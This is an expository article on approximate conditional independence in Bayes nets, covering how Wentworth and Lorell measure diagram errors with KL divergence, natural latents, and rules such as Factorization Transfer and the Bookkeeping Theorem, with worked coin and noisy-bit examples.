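# Approximate conditional independence and the diagram rules for Bayes-net errors

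## What are the diagrams for, and what does a reader need to know first?

A Bayes net, or Bayesian network, is a diagram in which arrows join random variables. Statisticians and computer scientists draw these diagrams to record which variables depend directly on which others. If no arrow joins two variables, they are independent given some set of the others. From a few such independences, one can often prove more just by redrawing the diagram.

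Exact independence is rare in practice, though. In his review essay *Causality and Statistical Learning* (2011), the statistician Andrew Gelman argued that in social science "there are no true zeroes", meaning that anything that could plausibly have an effect has at least a small one. He allowed some exceptions, mainly independences that an experimenter creates by design. Critics in the field also often point out that no finite sample can distinguish a very weak dependence from none at all, and *Faithlessness in Gaussian graphical models* (2024) takes this as a starting point. So a proof that assumes A and B are independent given C strictly applies to almost no variables that people have measured.

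We would like a different kind of proof, one that bounds the error in the conclusion in terms of the error in the assumption. Algorithms that extract a graph from data find independences that hold only approximately. In *Approximate Implication for Probabilistic Graphical Models*, Kenig (2023) posed the general question of how this error spreads to the further independences that people read off the graph. Late in 2023, John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on the theory of AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), published *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*, a set of rules for deriving diagrams from other diagrams while adding up the errors.

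### Probability and information in one table

A bag holds two coins. Coin A lands heads with probability 3/4, and coin B with probability 1/4. Someone draws a coin at random, without seeing which one it is, and flips it twice. Let Λ (capital lambda) be the coin and X1 and X2 the two flips.

| X1 | X2 | Λ = coin A | Λ = coin B | either coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | 9/32 | 1/32 | 10/32 |
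| heads | tails | 3/32 | 3/32 | 6/32 |
| tails | heads | 3/32 | 3/32 | 6/32 |
| tails | tails | 1/32 | 9/32 | 10/32 |

The eight numbers in the two middle columns are the joint distribution of the three variables, written P[Λ, X1, X2]. Adding the two numbers in each row gives the last column, which is the distribution of the flips alone. We get a conditional distribution by keeping only the cases that meet the condition and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. The first flip lands heads in 16 cases out of 32, and the second also lands heads in 10 of those 16, so P[X2 = heads | X1 = heads] is 5/8.

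Two variables are independent when their joint probabilities are the products of their separate ones. The flips are not independent, because a first head is evidence for coin A, which makes a second head more likely. Each flip lands heads half the time, so independence would put 8/32 in the top row of the last column, but the table has 10/32. Given the coin, however, the flips are independent. Coin A gives two heads with probability 9/16, which is 3/4 times 3/4, and the other cells work out the same way. In general, variables A and B are independent given C when P[A, B | C] = P[A | C] P[B | C] for every value of C that has positive probability.

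The chain rule of probability splits any joint distribution into a product of conditional ones:

P[Λ, X1, X2] = P[Λ] P[X1 | Λ] P[X2 | Λ, X1]

For coin A, heads, tails, this comes to 1/2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/32, as in the table. Any other order of the variables gives the same result. If we start from the flips, P[X1] P[X2 | X1] P[Λ | X1, X2] is 1/2 × 3/8 × 1/2, which is again 3/32.

The remaining quantities come from information theory and are measured in bits when logarithms are base 2. Entropy, H(X), measures uncertainty about X and is the average of log(1/p) over its outcomes, where p is each outcome's probability. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a flip of a coin known to be A has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known, so H(X1|Λ) is also 0.81 bits. Mutual information, I(X;Y), is the average reduction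 in uncertainty about X from learning Y, or H(X) − H(X|Y). One flip provides 0.19 bits of information about the coin and only 0.046 bits about the other flip. Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), is the same reduction when Z is already known. It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given Z, so I(X1;X2|Λ) is zero in the table.

Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes:

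DKL(P || Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The KL divergence DKL(P || Q) is the average of log(P/Q), taken under P. It is zero only when P and Q are the same, and infinite if Q rules out something that P allows. It is not symmetric. For example, if P is the last column of the table and Q is the distribution of two independent fair flips, with 1/4 in every row, then DKL(P || Q) is 0.0456 bits and DKL(Q || P) is 0.0466 bits. The first value is also the mutual information between the flips under P, because mutual information is the KL divergence from a joint distribution to the product of its marginal distributions. KL divergence therefore measures how wrong it is to claim that two variables are independent. That is the simplest case, and Wentworth and Lorell use KL divergence in the same way for any diagram.

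Now suppose that one time in ten, the person with the coin reports the first result again instead of flipping a second time. The two reports are no longer independent given the coin, and I(X1;X2|Λ) rises from zero to about 0.007 bits. If the second report always copied the first, it would be 0.81 bits. A yes-or-no test of independence doesn't distinguish these two cases, and neither does a graph that has to be exactly right, because both cases require an arrow between X1 and X2. *Graphical Models Induced by Irreversible Event Accumulation on Trees* (2026) makes this point more generally. The exact graph of conditional independences is not a continuous function of the distribution, and an arbitrarily small disturbance can add every missing edge while barely changing the sizes of the dependences. This is a good reason to track the size of each dependence in bits.

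### From a graph to a factorization

A directed acyclic graph is a set of points with arrows between some of them, and no route along the arrows that leads back to its own start. The parents of a variable are the variables with an arrow into it. Every such graph corresponds to a way of writing a joint distribution as a product, with one factor for each variable:

P[X1, ..., Xn] = ∏ P[Xi | parents of Xi]

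This is the factorization that the graph expresses. The chain rule is the special case where the graph has an arrow between every pair of variables. Every distribution satisfies that graph, so it carries no information. Removing an arrow drops a variable from one of the conditions, which is a claim about the distribution that may be false.

For the two coins, the diagram X1 ← Λ → X2 stands for the product P[Λ] P[X1|Λ] P[X2|Λ], which is the chain rule above with X1 dropped from the last factor. The product matches the table exactly for honest flips and differs slightly from it for the lazy flipper. A diagram of the same three variables with no arrows would put 1/8 (4/32) in each of the eight cells, a value that appears nowhere in the table.

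### A diagram as a property of a distribution

Most users of Bayes nets use them to build a new probability distribution. In a standard example, the season influences both the rain and the sprinkler, either can make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery. The modeller draws the arrows, supplies five conditional distributions, and multiplies them to get the joint distribution.

Wentworth and Lorell take the joint distribution as given, compute the factors from it, and check whether the product of those factors equals the original distribution. If it does, the distribution satisfies the diagram. A related idea appears earlier in Buntine's *Operations for Learning with Graphical Models* (1994), which equates a graphical model with the set of all distributions that meet its constraints. On that view, a distribution satisfies a diagram if it belongs to that diagram's set. Each line of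 a proof is then a diagram, and the proof shows that a distribution satisfying some diagrams must also satisfy another.

Unlike in causal modelling, an arrow in this notation does not mean that one variable causes another. The coin table satisfies X1 ← Λ → X2, which fits the physical story, but it also satisfies X1 → Λ → X2, which reads as if the first flip chose the coin. The second diagram stands for the factorization P[X1] P[Λ|X1] P[X2|Λ], which for heads, coin A, tails gives 1/2 × 3/4 × 1/4, again 3/32. Forcing the first flip to land heads would not change which coin came out of the bag, so the second diagram is wrong as a causal model even though it describes the table as accurately as the first.

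An arrow allows a dependence but does not imply one, so only the missing arrows constrain the distribution. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, stress that a graph's factorization need not be minimal, meaning that it may be possible to remove more arrows. For example, mutually independent variables satisfy every diagram over them, because conditioning a variable on its parents leaves its distribution P[Xi] unchanged.

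Causal structure learning uses the same graphs for a different purpose. It takes data or test results and produces a graph, or a family of graphs that the tests cannot distinguish. The PC algorithm (named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour) starts with a line between every two variables, deletes the line wherever a test finds the pair independent given some of the others, and then infers the directions of the remaining lines where it can. FCI, for "fast causal inference", extends the method to cases with unmeasured common causes.

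For that step the algorithms assume faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data reflects a separation in the true graph. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail. A hidden variable U affects both V1 (with strength a) and V2 (with strength b), and V1 affects V2 with strength c. The covariance of V1 and V2 is ab + c. If a = 0.5, b = 0.8 and c = −0.4, V1 and V2 are uncorrelated, although raising V1 by one unit would lower V2 by 0.4 on average. The usual defence is that exact cancellation has probability zero, but near-cancellation has positive probability and can look the same at any finite sample size.

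The diagram rules take graphs as input and produce graphs as output. They rely on the opposite implication, from separation in the graph to independence in the distribution, so they need no faithfulness assumption, and cancellations like this one cannot invalidate them. The rules don't determine which graph to start with, so the user has to supply the first diagrams, along with some argument or measurement of how closely each one holds.

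### Latents, mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell wanted the rules for proofs about latent variables. The observables are the variables whose joint distribution is taken as given, and a latent is a further variable added to explain them. *Natural Latents: The Math*, the post for which the rules were a prelude, specifies a latent by its distribution given the observables, P[Λ|X]. For the two flips, the latent "which coin" is specified by the probability of coin A, which is 9/10 after two heads, 1/2 after one head and one tail, and 1/10 after two tails. Those three numbers and the last column of the table are enough to rebuild the other columns. Different people can attach different latents to the same observables, and the observables need not prove any of them wrong.

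A latent mediates between the observables if they are independent given it. The coin mediates between the flips, and the unknown bias of a die mediates between any number of rolls. The temperature very nearly mediates between two well-separated chunks of gas in a container at equilibrium. Chaos scrambles the molecular detail, so once the temperature is known, knowing where the molecules are in one chunk doesn't help predict the other. Mediators are easy to find because they can contain extra information. The complete microscopic state of one chunk also mediates between the two chunks, and so does the temperature together with the result of an unrelated die roll.

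Redundancy, by contrast, limits what a latent can contain, because it requires the latent's information to be available from more than one part of the observables. In the weaker, stochastic version, part of the observables gives as much information about the latent as all of them do. For example, any 999 of a thousand die rolls give nearly the same estimate of the die's bias as all thousand. In the stronger, deterministic version, each observable alone determines the latent. Wentworth and Lorell used the weaker condition in 2023 and the stronger one in their 2025 paper. Under either version, a redundant latent may contain very little, such as one bit recording whether the gas is above 50°C, but it cannot contain much that is specific to one chunk.

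A natural latent satisfies both conditions at once, and in the table the coin does not. It mediates perfectly, but a single flip leaves 0.81 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about which coin it is. Ten flips leave about 0.16 bits, and a hundred leave less than a millionth of a bit. So if the observables are two batches of a hundred flips, the coin still mediates exactly, and either batch almost certainly identifies it. Similarly, temperature is a natural latent between chunks of gas because any one chunk is enough to estimate it well. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, a companion post, also applies the idea to everyday categories, suggesting that what dogs have in common, as opposed to the details of a particular dog, would be a natural latent between individual dogs.

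The conditions are stricter than these examples suggest. Unlike the underlying bias, the exact frequencies of the faces over a thousand rolls meet neither condition. Someone with the exact frequencies and 999 of the rolls can work out the last roll by subtraction, so the rolls are not independent given the frequencies. Leaving one roll out also loses information about the frequencies. The bias works partly because it remains slightly uncertain even after all thousand rolls.

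### Why the proofs had to survive approximation

The motivating problem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but think in different terms. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice explains a list of numbers as rolls of one biased die, and Bob explains the same list with a large neural network. The question is whether anything inside Bob's network must correspond to the die's bias in Alice's model. Wentworth and Lorell ask the same question about people and AI systems, and about the concepts of an old scientific theory when a new one replaces it. In brief, their theorems show that something must correspond when Alice's latent is natural and Bob's mediates between the same observables.

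An exact version of such a theorem would apply to almost nothing, not even the examples that motivate it. Suppose each batch of a hundred flips had to determine the latent with certainty. Then some function of the first batch would always have to equal some function of the second. But every pair of batches is possible, even a hundred heads followed by a hundred tails, so both functions must be constant, and a constant carries no information about the coin. More generally, a distribution that gives every combination of observables positive probability has an exact natural latent only if the observables are independent, and then the latent is trivial. The interesting cases are therefore all approximate. In *Natural Latents: The Math* (27 December 2023), Wentworth and Lorell named the handling of approximation as the major piece missing from their earlier work on the subject.

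The September 2025 paper restates the theory for two agents, with the stronger redundancy condition and shorter proofs. Its appendix keeps only some of the 2023 rules and adds a lemma for attaching an extra copy of a nearly determined variable to a diagram.

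## How is the error of a diagram measured?

The product of factors that a diagram stands for is itself a probability distribution. Wentworth and Lorell take the error of the diagram to be the KL divergence from the true distribution to this product:

ε = DKL( P[X1, ..., Xn] || ∏ P[Xi | parents of Xi] )

P satisfies the diagram to within any number of bits at least this large. The factors come from P itself, so the diagram has no free parameters.

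If each variable has finitely many values, the error is always finite. Any combination of values with positive probability under P also has positive probability under the product, because each value in it has positive probability given the values of its parents.

### One term for each variable

List the variables in an order that puts parents before their children. Every directed acyclic graph has at least one such order. The chain rule writes P as a product of factors P[Xi | X<i], where X<i stands for all the variables before Xi. Now both distributions in the KL divergence are products with one factor per variable, and the logarithm of their ratio is a sum:

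ε = Σ E[ log( P[Xi | X<i] / P[Xi | parents of Xi] ) ]

The average of −log P[Xi | parents of Xi] is the conditional entropy of Xi given its parents, and the average of −log P[Xi | X<i] is its conditional entropy given everything earlier. So each term is a difference between two entropies, H(Xi | parents of Xi) − H(Xi | X<i). It is the uncertainty about Xi that the parents leave and that the other earlier variables would remove, which is a conditional mutual information:

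ε = Σ I(Xi ; earlier non-parents of Xi | parents of Xi)

None of these terms can be negative, so a mistake about one variable cannot cancel a mistake about another. A variable adds nothing to the error if all the earlier variables are its parents. The total error is zero exactly when every variable is independent of its earlier non-parents given its parents.

For the bag with two coins, the diagram with no arrows among the coin Λ and its two flips has an error of 0.38 bits, whichever order the variables are taken in. In the order Λ, X1, X2, the first term is zero and each flip contributes the 0.189 bits it shares with the coin. In the order X1, X2, Λ, the first term is again zero, the second flip contributes the 0.046 bits it shares with the first, and the coin contributes 0.332 bits. The order affects only how the total divides among the variables, because the entropies H(Xi | X<i) add up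 to the joint entropy H(X1, ..., Xn) in any order. The total therefore equals the sum of the H(Xi | parents of Xi) minus the joint entropy.

Each term involves the incoming arrows of only one variable, so we can take different variables' arrows from different diagrams and still account for the error, as in the Frankenstein Rule.

The exact error can require a lot of computation, even for a diagram with few arrows. The factors need only small tables, but the joint entropy needs a table over all the variables, which grows exponentially with their number, as Scutari notes in *Entropy and the Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Bayesian Networks* (2023). For thirty yes-or-no variables, that table has about a billion cells. The error is much easier to compute for normal distributions, because the formula needs only their covariance matrix.

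### Mediation

For two observables, the mediation diagram is X1 ← Λ → X2. In the order Λ, X1, X2, the first two terms vanish and the third is I(X2;X1|Λ), so this is the entire mediation error. With n observables, each one after the first contributes a term:

ε = I(X2;X1|Λ) + I(X3;X1,X2|Λ) + ... + I(Xn;X1,...,Xn−1|Λ)

Each term compares an observable with all the earlier ones together, because checking only pairs can miss a dependence. Suppose X1 and X2 are independent fair bits, X3 is 0 when they agree and 1 when they differ, and Λ is a constant. Every pair of observables is independent, but the first two determine the third, so the mediation error is 1 bit.

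The split also shows how much error conditioning on an exact frequency can add. Let Λ be the exact number of heads in a thousand flips of a fair coin. Without Λ, the flips are independent and the error is zero. Conditioning on Λ raises the error to about 5.3 bits, summed over the thousand terms. The last term alone contributes 0.999 bits, because Λ and the first 999 flips determine the last flip.

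Some authors start from the mutual informations instead of the diagrams. *A visual guide to natural latents* does this for both mediation and redundancy, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* uses the same translation in a short algebraic proof of one of Wentworth and Lorell's theorems. Because the split is an equality, the translation is exact and the errors stay the same size.

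### Redundancy

With two observables, the diagram X2 → X1 → Λ represents the claim that X1 contains all the information about the latent Λ that X1 and X2 contain together. In the order X2, X1, Λ, only Λ has an earlier non-parent, which is X2. The error is therefore I(Λ;X2|X1), the information X2 adds about Λ when X1 is already known. The diagram X1 → X2 → Λ has error I(Λ;X1|X2), and redundancy requires both errors to be small. *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* points out that when both errors are exactly zero, P[Λ|X1] and P[Λ|X2] must agree for every pair of X1 and X2 values that can occur together.

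With more than two observables, redundancy can be weak or strong, depending on how many observables are needed to learn about the latent Λ. Under weak redundancy, the observables are enough even with any one of them left out, and the error for leaving out Xi is I(Λ ; Xi | all the other observables). Under strong redundancy, any single observable is enough, and the error for Xi is I(Λ ; all the other observables | Xi). With two observables, the conditions are the same because leaving one out leaves a single observable.

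*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* measures both errors on an artificial system where they differ greatly. The latent is a normal variable with standard deviation 1, and each of the 24 observables is a reading of it with independent noise of standard deviation 0.5. The mediation error is zero up to rounding, the weak redundancy error is 0.030 bits, and the strong redundancy error is 2.14 bits.

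Both redundancy errors are easy to check by hand. The precision of a normal variable is 1 divided by its variance. The latent starts with precision 1, and each reading adds 1/0.5², or 4, so the precision is 5 after one reading, 93 after twenty-three and 97 after all twenty-four. The information that the remaining readings would add is half the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the final precision to the current one. In the weak case, the one remaining reading would add only ½ log(97/93) = 0.030 bits, while in the strong case the twenty-three remaining readings would add ½ log(97/5) = 2.14 bits.

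The usual remedy is to group the observables into a few large chunks and treat each chunk as one observable. For two batches of twelve readings, the precision after one batch is 49, and the strong error falls to ½ log(97/49), or 0.49 bits. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* recommends splitting a thousand die rolls into two batches of 500.

The conditions so far are stochastic, so the latent can remain uncertain even when every observed variable is known. A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a 2025 post whose central proof later failed, gives an example. Whether a bathroom mirror is foggy and whether someone's skin has goose pimples both depend on the temperature. Once we know whether the mirror is foggy, the skin may add almost no information about the temperature, yet the two together don't determine it. Another commenter noted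 that this requires the mirror and the skin to respond at about the same temperature.

Deterministic redundancy rules out such cases. Its error is H(Λ|Xi), which the chain rule for entropy relates to the stochastic error:

H(Λ|X1) = I(Λ;X2|X1) + H(Λ|X1,X2)

The last term is the uncertainty about the latent that remains when both observables are known. It cannot be negative, so a latent's stochastic redundancy error is never larger than its deterministic error. But the deterministic error can be much larger. For example, appending fifty unrelated coin flips to a latent adds 50 bits to its deterministic error but does not change its stochastic redundancy error or its mediation error. A continuous latent, such as the one in the 24-reading example, has unlimited digits, so noisy readings cannot satisfy the deterministic condition, even approximately, unless the latent is rounded.

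### The same variable written twice

Wentworth and Lorell write "X determines Y" as the diagram Y ← X → Y, which repeats Y even though a Bayes net normally has one node per variable. Read as a mediation diagram, it means that Y is independent of itself given X. Only a constant is independent of itself, so Y must be constant once X is known.

The error follows from the same definition as for any other diagram. Treat the two nodes as separate variables, Y and a perfect copy Y'. The true distribution gives probability P[x, y] to the outcomes in which both equal y, and probability zero to any outcome in which they differ. The diagram's factorization is P[x] P[y|x] P[y'|x], which draws the two copies separately. The outcomes where they differ drop out of the KL divergence, because the expectation is under the true distribution. On the rest, the ratio inside the logarithm is

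P[x, y] / ( P[x] P[y|x] P[y|x] ) = 1 / P[y|x]

and the average of log(1/P[y|x]) is H(Y|X). The per-variable split gives the same answer in one line, since the only term is I(Y;Y|X), and a variable's information about itself is its entropy.

Suppose that, given some value of X, Y is 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. Two separate draws give 0 and 0 with probability 0.81, 1 and 1 with probability 0.01, and different values with probability 0.18. The true probabilities of these outcomes are 0.9, 0.1 and 0. The KL divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.81) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.01), or about 0.47 bits, which is the entropy of a bit with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1.

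With this notation, we can write deterministic redundancy in a proof as one diagram Λ ← Xi → Λ for each observable, with errors in the same units as those of the other diagrams. Wentworth and Lorell also use the inequality I(Y;Z|X) ≤ H(Y|X), for any variable Z. If a tenth of a bit of uncertainty about Y remains once X is known, another variable can provide at most a tenth of a bit more information about Y.

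When Y is discrete, low conditional entropy H(Y|X) means that some function of X equals Y with high probability. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open in a footnote whether this is true. If the most likely value of Y given x has probability p, then the entropy of Y given x is at least log(1/p), because every other value's log(1/probability) is at least as large. In bits, log(1/p) is at least 1.44 × (1 − p), and 1 − p is the probability that guessing the most likely value is wrong. Averaged over x, that guess is wrong with probability at most 0.69 × H(Y|X).

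The reverse implication does not hold, because a function of X can usually give Y correctly even when the conditional entropy of Y given X is large. Suppose the function is correct 99% of the time, and the other 1% of the time Y is a random 1,000-bit string. The conditional entropy is then about 10 bits, because the rare case contributes 1% of 1,000 bits.

### Two noisy copies of a bit

Let Λ be a fair bit, and let X1 and X2 be copies of it, each wrong with probability 0.1 independently of the other. The diagram errors are all easy to compute for this example.

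Given Λ, the copies are independent by construction, so the mediation error is zero.

For deterministic redundancy, given either copy, Λ has the other value with probability 0.1. H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2) are therefore each the entropy of a bit with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, which is 0.469 bits.

For stochastic redundancy, we also need the uncertainty about Λ that remains once both copies are known. The copies disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and then Λ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which leaves 1 bit. They agree with probability 0.82, and then both are wrong with probability 0.01/0.82, or about 1 in 82, which leaves 0.095 bits. The average is 0.18 × 1 + 0.82 × 0.095, or 0.258 bits. The stochastic error is the information about Λ that the second copy adds to the first, which is 0.469 − 0.258 = 0.211 bits.

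The deterministic error is 0.258 bits larger than the stochastic error because it also counts the uncertainty about Λ that remains when both copies are known.

Comparing the errors of other latents on the same two observables helps us judge whether 0.21 or 0.47 bits is small. *A visual guide to natural latents* works out the general pattern for a constant, which contains no information, and for a latent that contains both observables in full. The table gives the errors in bits for these two latents, the hidden bit, and the first copy used as a latent. Where there are two numbers, the first is the error given X1 and the second is the error given X2.

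| Latent | Mediation | Stochastic redundancy | Deterministic redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hidden bit | 0 | 0.21, 0.21 | 0.47, 0.47 |
| A constant | 0.32 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| The first copy | 0 | 0, 0.68 | 0, 0.68 |
| Both copies | 0 | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.68, 0.68 |

The constant fails only the mediation condition, where its error is I(X1;X2), all the information that the copies share. This error is a useful baseline because achieving it requires finding no structure in the data. The hidden bit's largest error is 0.21 bits under the stochastic conditions, which is less than the constant's 0.32, but it rises to 0.47 bits under the deterministic conditions, where the constant does better. At this noise level, the hidden bit is therefore a poor deterministic natural latent, even though it seems like an obvious explanation.

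If the noise drops so that each copy is wrong only one time in a hundred, the hidden bit's stochastic and deterministic errors fall to 0.060 and 0.081 bits, while the constant's mediation error rises to 0.86 bits.

### What a small error means in use

If a forecaster gives probability q to the outcome that occurs, the log-loss is log(1/q). This is zero bits when q is 1, 1 bit when q is 1/2, and more than 1 bit when q is below 1/2. The KL divergence from P to a factorization is the average extra log-loss from predicting with the factorization instead of with P. Scutari describes KL divergence as the loss function that machine learning tries to minimise. A diagram's error is the same measure applied to the decision to leave out some arrows.

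A forecaster who correctly uses both noisy copies to predict Λ loses 0.258 bits on average. A forecaster who trusts the diagram X2 → X1 → Λ ignores the second copy and loses 0.469 bits. The difference, 0.211 bits, is the diagram's error. More than half of it, 0.13 bits, comes from the 18 percent of cases in which the copies disagree. In those cases the diagram implies odds of nine to one in favour of the first copy, but the true odds are even.

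The error also determines how quickly evidence against a diagram accumulates. Each independent sample adds ε bits, on average, to the logarithm of the odds of P against the factorization. For the person who repeats the first coin flip one time in ten, the mediation error was about 0.007 bits. Ten pairs of flips, with the coin recorded each time, would typically provide almost no evidence, while a thousand pairs would provide about 7 bits, or odds of a little over a hundred to one.

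All of these are averages under P, so a rare event contributes little, even if the diagram is badly wrong about it. Suppose a power station has two backup pumps that fail only together, on one day in a million. In a diagram with no arrow between the pumps, their failures are independent, so the chance of a double failure is one in a trillion, which is too low by a factor of a million. Yet the diagram's error, I(X1;X2), is only about 0.00002 bits, the entropy of a one-in-a-million event.

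That diagram is nearly perfect by the standards of the other examples, and it works well for predicting an ordinary day. Someone deciding whether to install a third pump would need to use a different measure or condition on the days when something fails. On those days, knowing the state of one pump tells you the state of the other, and the diagram gives a probability of one in a million to something that always happens then.

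## Which changes to a single diagram leave its error no larger?

A diagram's error compares P with the product of P's own conditional distributions. Many other distributions satisfy the same diagram, and a modeller often already has one of them. Wentworth and Lorell's *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* gives the example of a slightly biased die whose rolls are slightly correlated. P is the true distribution of the rolls, and Q is a simple model in which the rolls are independent and every face is equally likely, so Q satisfies the diagram with no arrows. If Q is also close to P, we would like to conclude that P nearly satisfies that diagram.

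Under the Factorization Transfer Rule, if a distribution Q satisfies a diagram exactly and DKL(P || Q) is at most ε, then P satisfies the diagram to within ε.

To prove it, list the variables with parents before children. Because Q satisfies the diagram, Q[Xi | X<i] equals Q[Xi | parents of Xi]. Applying the chain rule to both distributions gives

DKL(P || Q) = Σ E[ log( P[Xi | X<i] / Q[Xi | parents of Xi] ) ]

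Now multiply and divide by P[Xi | parents of Xi] inside each logarithm, and split the result into two sums:

DKL(P || Q) = Σ E[ log( P[Xi | X<i] / P[Xi | parents of Xi] ) ] + Σ E[ log( P[Xi | parents of Xi] / Q[Xi | parents of Xi] ) ]

The sum on the left is the diagram's error under P, in the per-variable form. Each term on the right is a KL divergence from P's conditional distribution to Q's, averaged over the values of the parents, so it cannot be negative. The error is therefore at most DKL(P || Q).

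The two are equal when the sum on the right is zero, which happens when Q uses P's own conditional distributions. The sum is positive for any Q that differs from those conditionals on cases that occur under P. So among all the distributions that satisfy a diagram, the product of P's conditionals is the closest to P in KL divergence, and the diagram's error is that smallest divergence.

For example, suppose Q models the two flips of a coin from the bag as independent, each landing heads with probability 0.6. Then DKL(P || Q) is 0.1045 bits, of which 0.0456 bits come from leaving out the arrow between the flips and 0.0589 bits come from the wrong bias. Correcting the bias would reduce the error to 0.0456 bits, the smallest error possible without the arrow.

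### The Bookkeeping Theorem

*Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* (2023) listed several minor rules for changing one diagram into another, mostly without proof. In October 2024, Wentworth added a theorem in the comments that covers all the correct ones: if every distribution that satisfies diagram 1 also satisfies diagram 2, then for any distribution P, diagram 2's error is no larger than diagram 1's.

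To prove this, let Q be the product of P's conditionals given by diagram 1, so that DKL(P || Q) is the error of diagram 1. Q satisfies diagram 1 exactly, so by assumption it satisfies diagram 2 exactly. By Factorization Transfer, P then satisfies diagram 2 to within DKL(P || Q).

Q may give positive probability to a combination of parent values that never occurs under P, in which case P does not define a conditional distribution for that combination. Any distribution can be used there, because the KL divergence averages only over cases that occur under P.

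We can also see the theorem geometrically. Each diagram has a set of distributions that satisfy it, and its error is the distance from P to the nearest member of that set. If diagram 2's set contains diagram 1's, then diagram 2's nearest member is no farther from P than diagram 1's. When two diagrams imply each other, their sets are the same, so their errors are equal.

This reduces many questions about approximation to questions about exact factorizations, which textbooks already answer. But the proof requires a Q that is close to P and satisfies the starting assumption exactly. Such a Q always exists for a single diagram but may not exist for two diagrams together, so merging several diagrams requires a separate argument.

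### Adding arrows and merging nodes

Adding an arrow to a diagram never increases its error, as long as the arrow does not create a loop. Suppose the new arrow runs from Xj to Xk. Since it creates no loop, we can order the variables with parents before children and with Xj before Xk. If P satisfies the original diagram, Xk is independent of its earlier non-parents given its parents, and Xj is one of those non-parents. Conditioning on Xj as well therefore does not change the distribution of Xk, so P also satisfies the new diagram. The Bookkeeping Theorem extends this to the approximate case.

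In the per-variable split, adding an arrow Xj → Xk changes only the term for Xk, which falls by exactly I(Xk;Xj | old parents of Xk). With no arrows among the coin Λ and its two flips, the error is 0.38 bits. Adding X1 → X2 lowers it by 0.046 bits, the information one flip gives about the other. Adding Λ → X1 instead lowers it by 0.189 bits, and adding Λ → X2 as well brings it to zero.

One reader objected that adding an arrow breaks Markov equivalence. Two diagrams are Markov equivalent if exactly the same distributions satisfy both, which requires the same pairs of variables to have an arrow between them. Some distribution must therefore satisfy one of the two diagrams and violate the other, and the reader worried that P might be such a distribution.

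The worry is unfounded because the diagram that such a distribution violates is always the one with no arrow. If A and B are always equal, for example, their distribution violates that diagram but satisfies A → B, as every distribution of two variables does. Vanessa Kosoy, in the same comments, described the relevant relation as asymmetric. Every distribution compatible with the first diagram must be compatible with the second, but the converse need not hold. Equivalence would be necessary if a proof had to run backwards, for instance by deleting arrows, but the rules do not allow that.

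Each new arrow, however, removes a constraint on P, and a complete diagram, with an arrow between every two variables, places no constraint on P. Statisticians who choose diagrams by how well they fit data have the same problem. Chickering (1995) points out in *A Transformational Characterization of Equivalent Bayesian Network Structures* that a complete network always achieves the highest likelihood, so many scoring methods subtract a penalty for the number of parameters. In a proof, the diagram we are trying to reach limits how many arrows we can add.

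We can also merge two nodes A and B into one node that keeps all their incoming and outgoing arrows, again provided this creates no loop. To see why, we order the variables to fit the merged diagram, with A just before B. We then add arrows until A and B have the same outside parents, A is a parent of B, and every child of one is also a child of the other. All these arrows run forward in the order, so none creates a loop. The factors for A and B now multiply to P[A, B | outside parents], which is the factor for the merged node.

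In the chain X1 → X2 → X3 → X4, merging X2 and X3 gives X1 → (X2, X3) → X4. The new diagram requires only that X4 be independent of X1 given both X2 and X3. We could not merge X1 and X3, because X2 would then be both a child and a parent of the merged node.

Splitting a merged node back into two parts leaves the error unchanged if we put an arrow between the parts and let each keep all the merged node's arrows, because P[A, B | U] = P[A | U] P[B | A, U]. Adding a new variable also leaves the error unchanged if we place it last and draw an arrow to it from every other variable, because its term in the error is then zero. With these two moves, we can rewrite diagrams over different variables as diagrams over the same ones.

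### Reading an independence off a diagram

Most of the independences a diagram implies can't be read from its separate factors, so we have to follow paths through the diagram to find them. A path is a route from one variable to another that can follow each arrow forwards or backwards. At each variable between the two ends, the path's arrows meet in one of three ways.

In a chain, A → B → C, information passes from A to C through B. Rain makes the pavement wet and wet pavement is slippery, so rain is evidence of slipperiness. If we already know whether the pavement is wet, rain is no further evidence of slipperiness, so conditioning on B blocks the path.

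In a fork, A ← B → C, B influences both A and C, just as the coin from the bag influences both of its flips. Conditioning on B again blocks the path.

In a collider, A → B ← C, both arrows point at the middle variable, and conditioning on B opens the path between A and C instead of blocking it. If A and C are independent fair bits and B records whether they differ, A alone gives no information about C, but A and B together determine C, so I(A;C|B) is 1 bit. Conditioning on a descendant of B, a variable reachable from B by following arrows forward, can also open the path, because the descendant is evidence about B.

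A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider where neither the middle variable nor any of its descendants is in Z. Z d-separates A and B if it blocks every path between them. Koller's *Bayesian Networks* states the standard theorem that if P factorizes over the diagram and Z d-separates A and B, then A and B are independent given Z under P.

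The pavement diagram from the first section contains all three cases. Two paths join rain and sprinkler, one through a fork at season and the other through a collider at wet. Season alone d-separates rain and sprinkler because it blocks the fork and leaves the collider closed. Adding slippery to the conditioning set opens the collider, because slippery is a descendant of wet. For example, if someone slips on a summer day without rain, the sprinkler was probably on.

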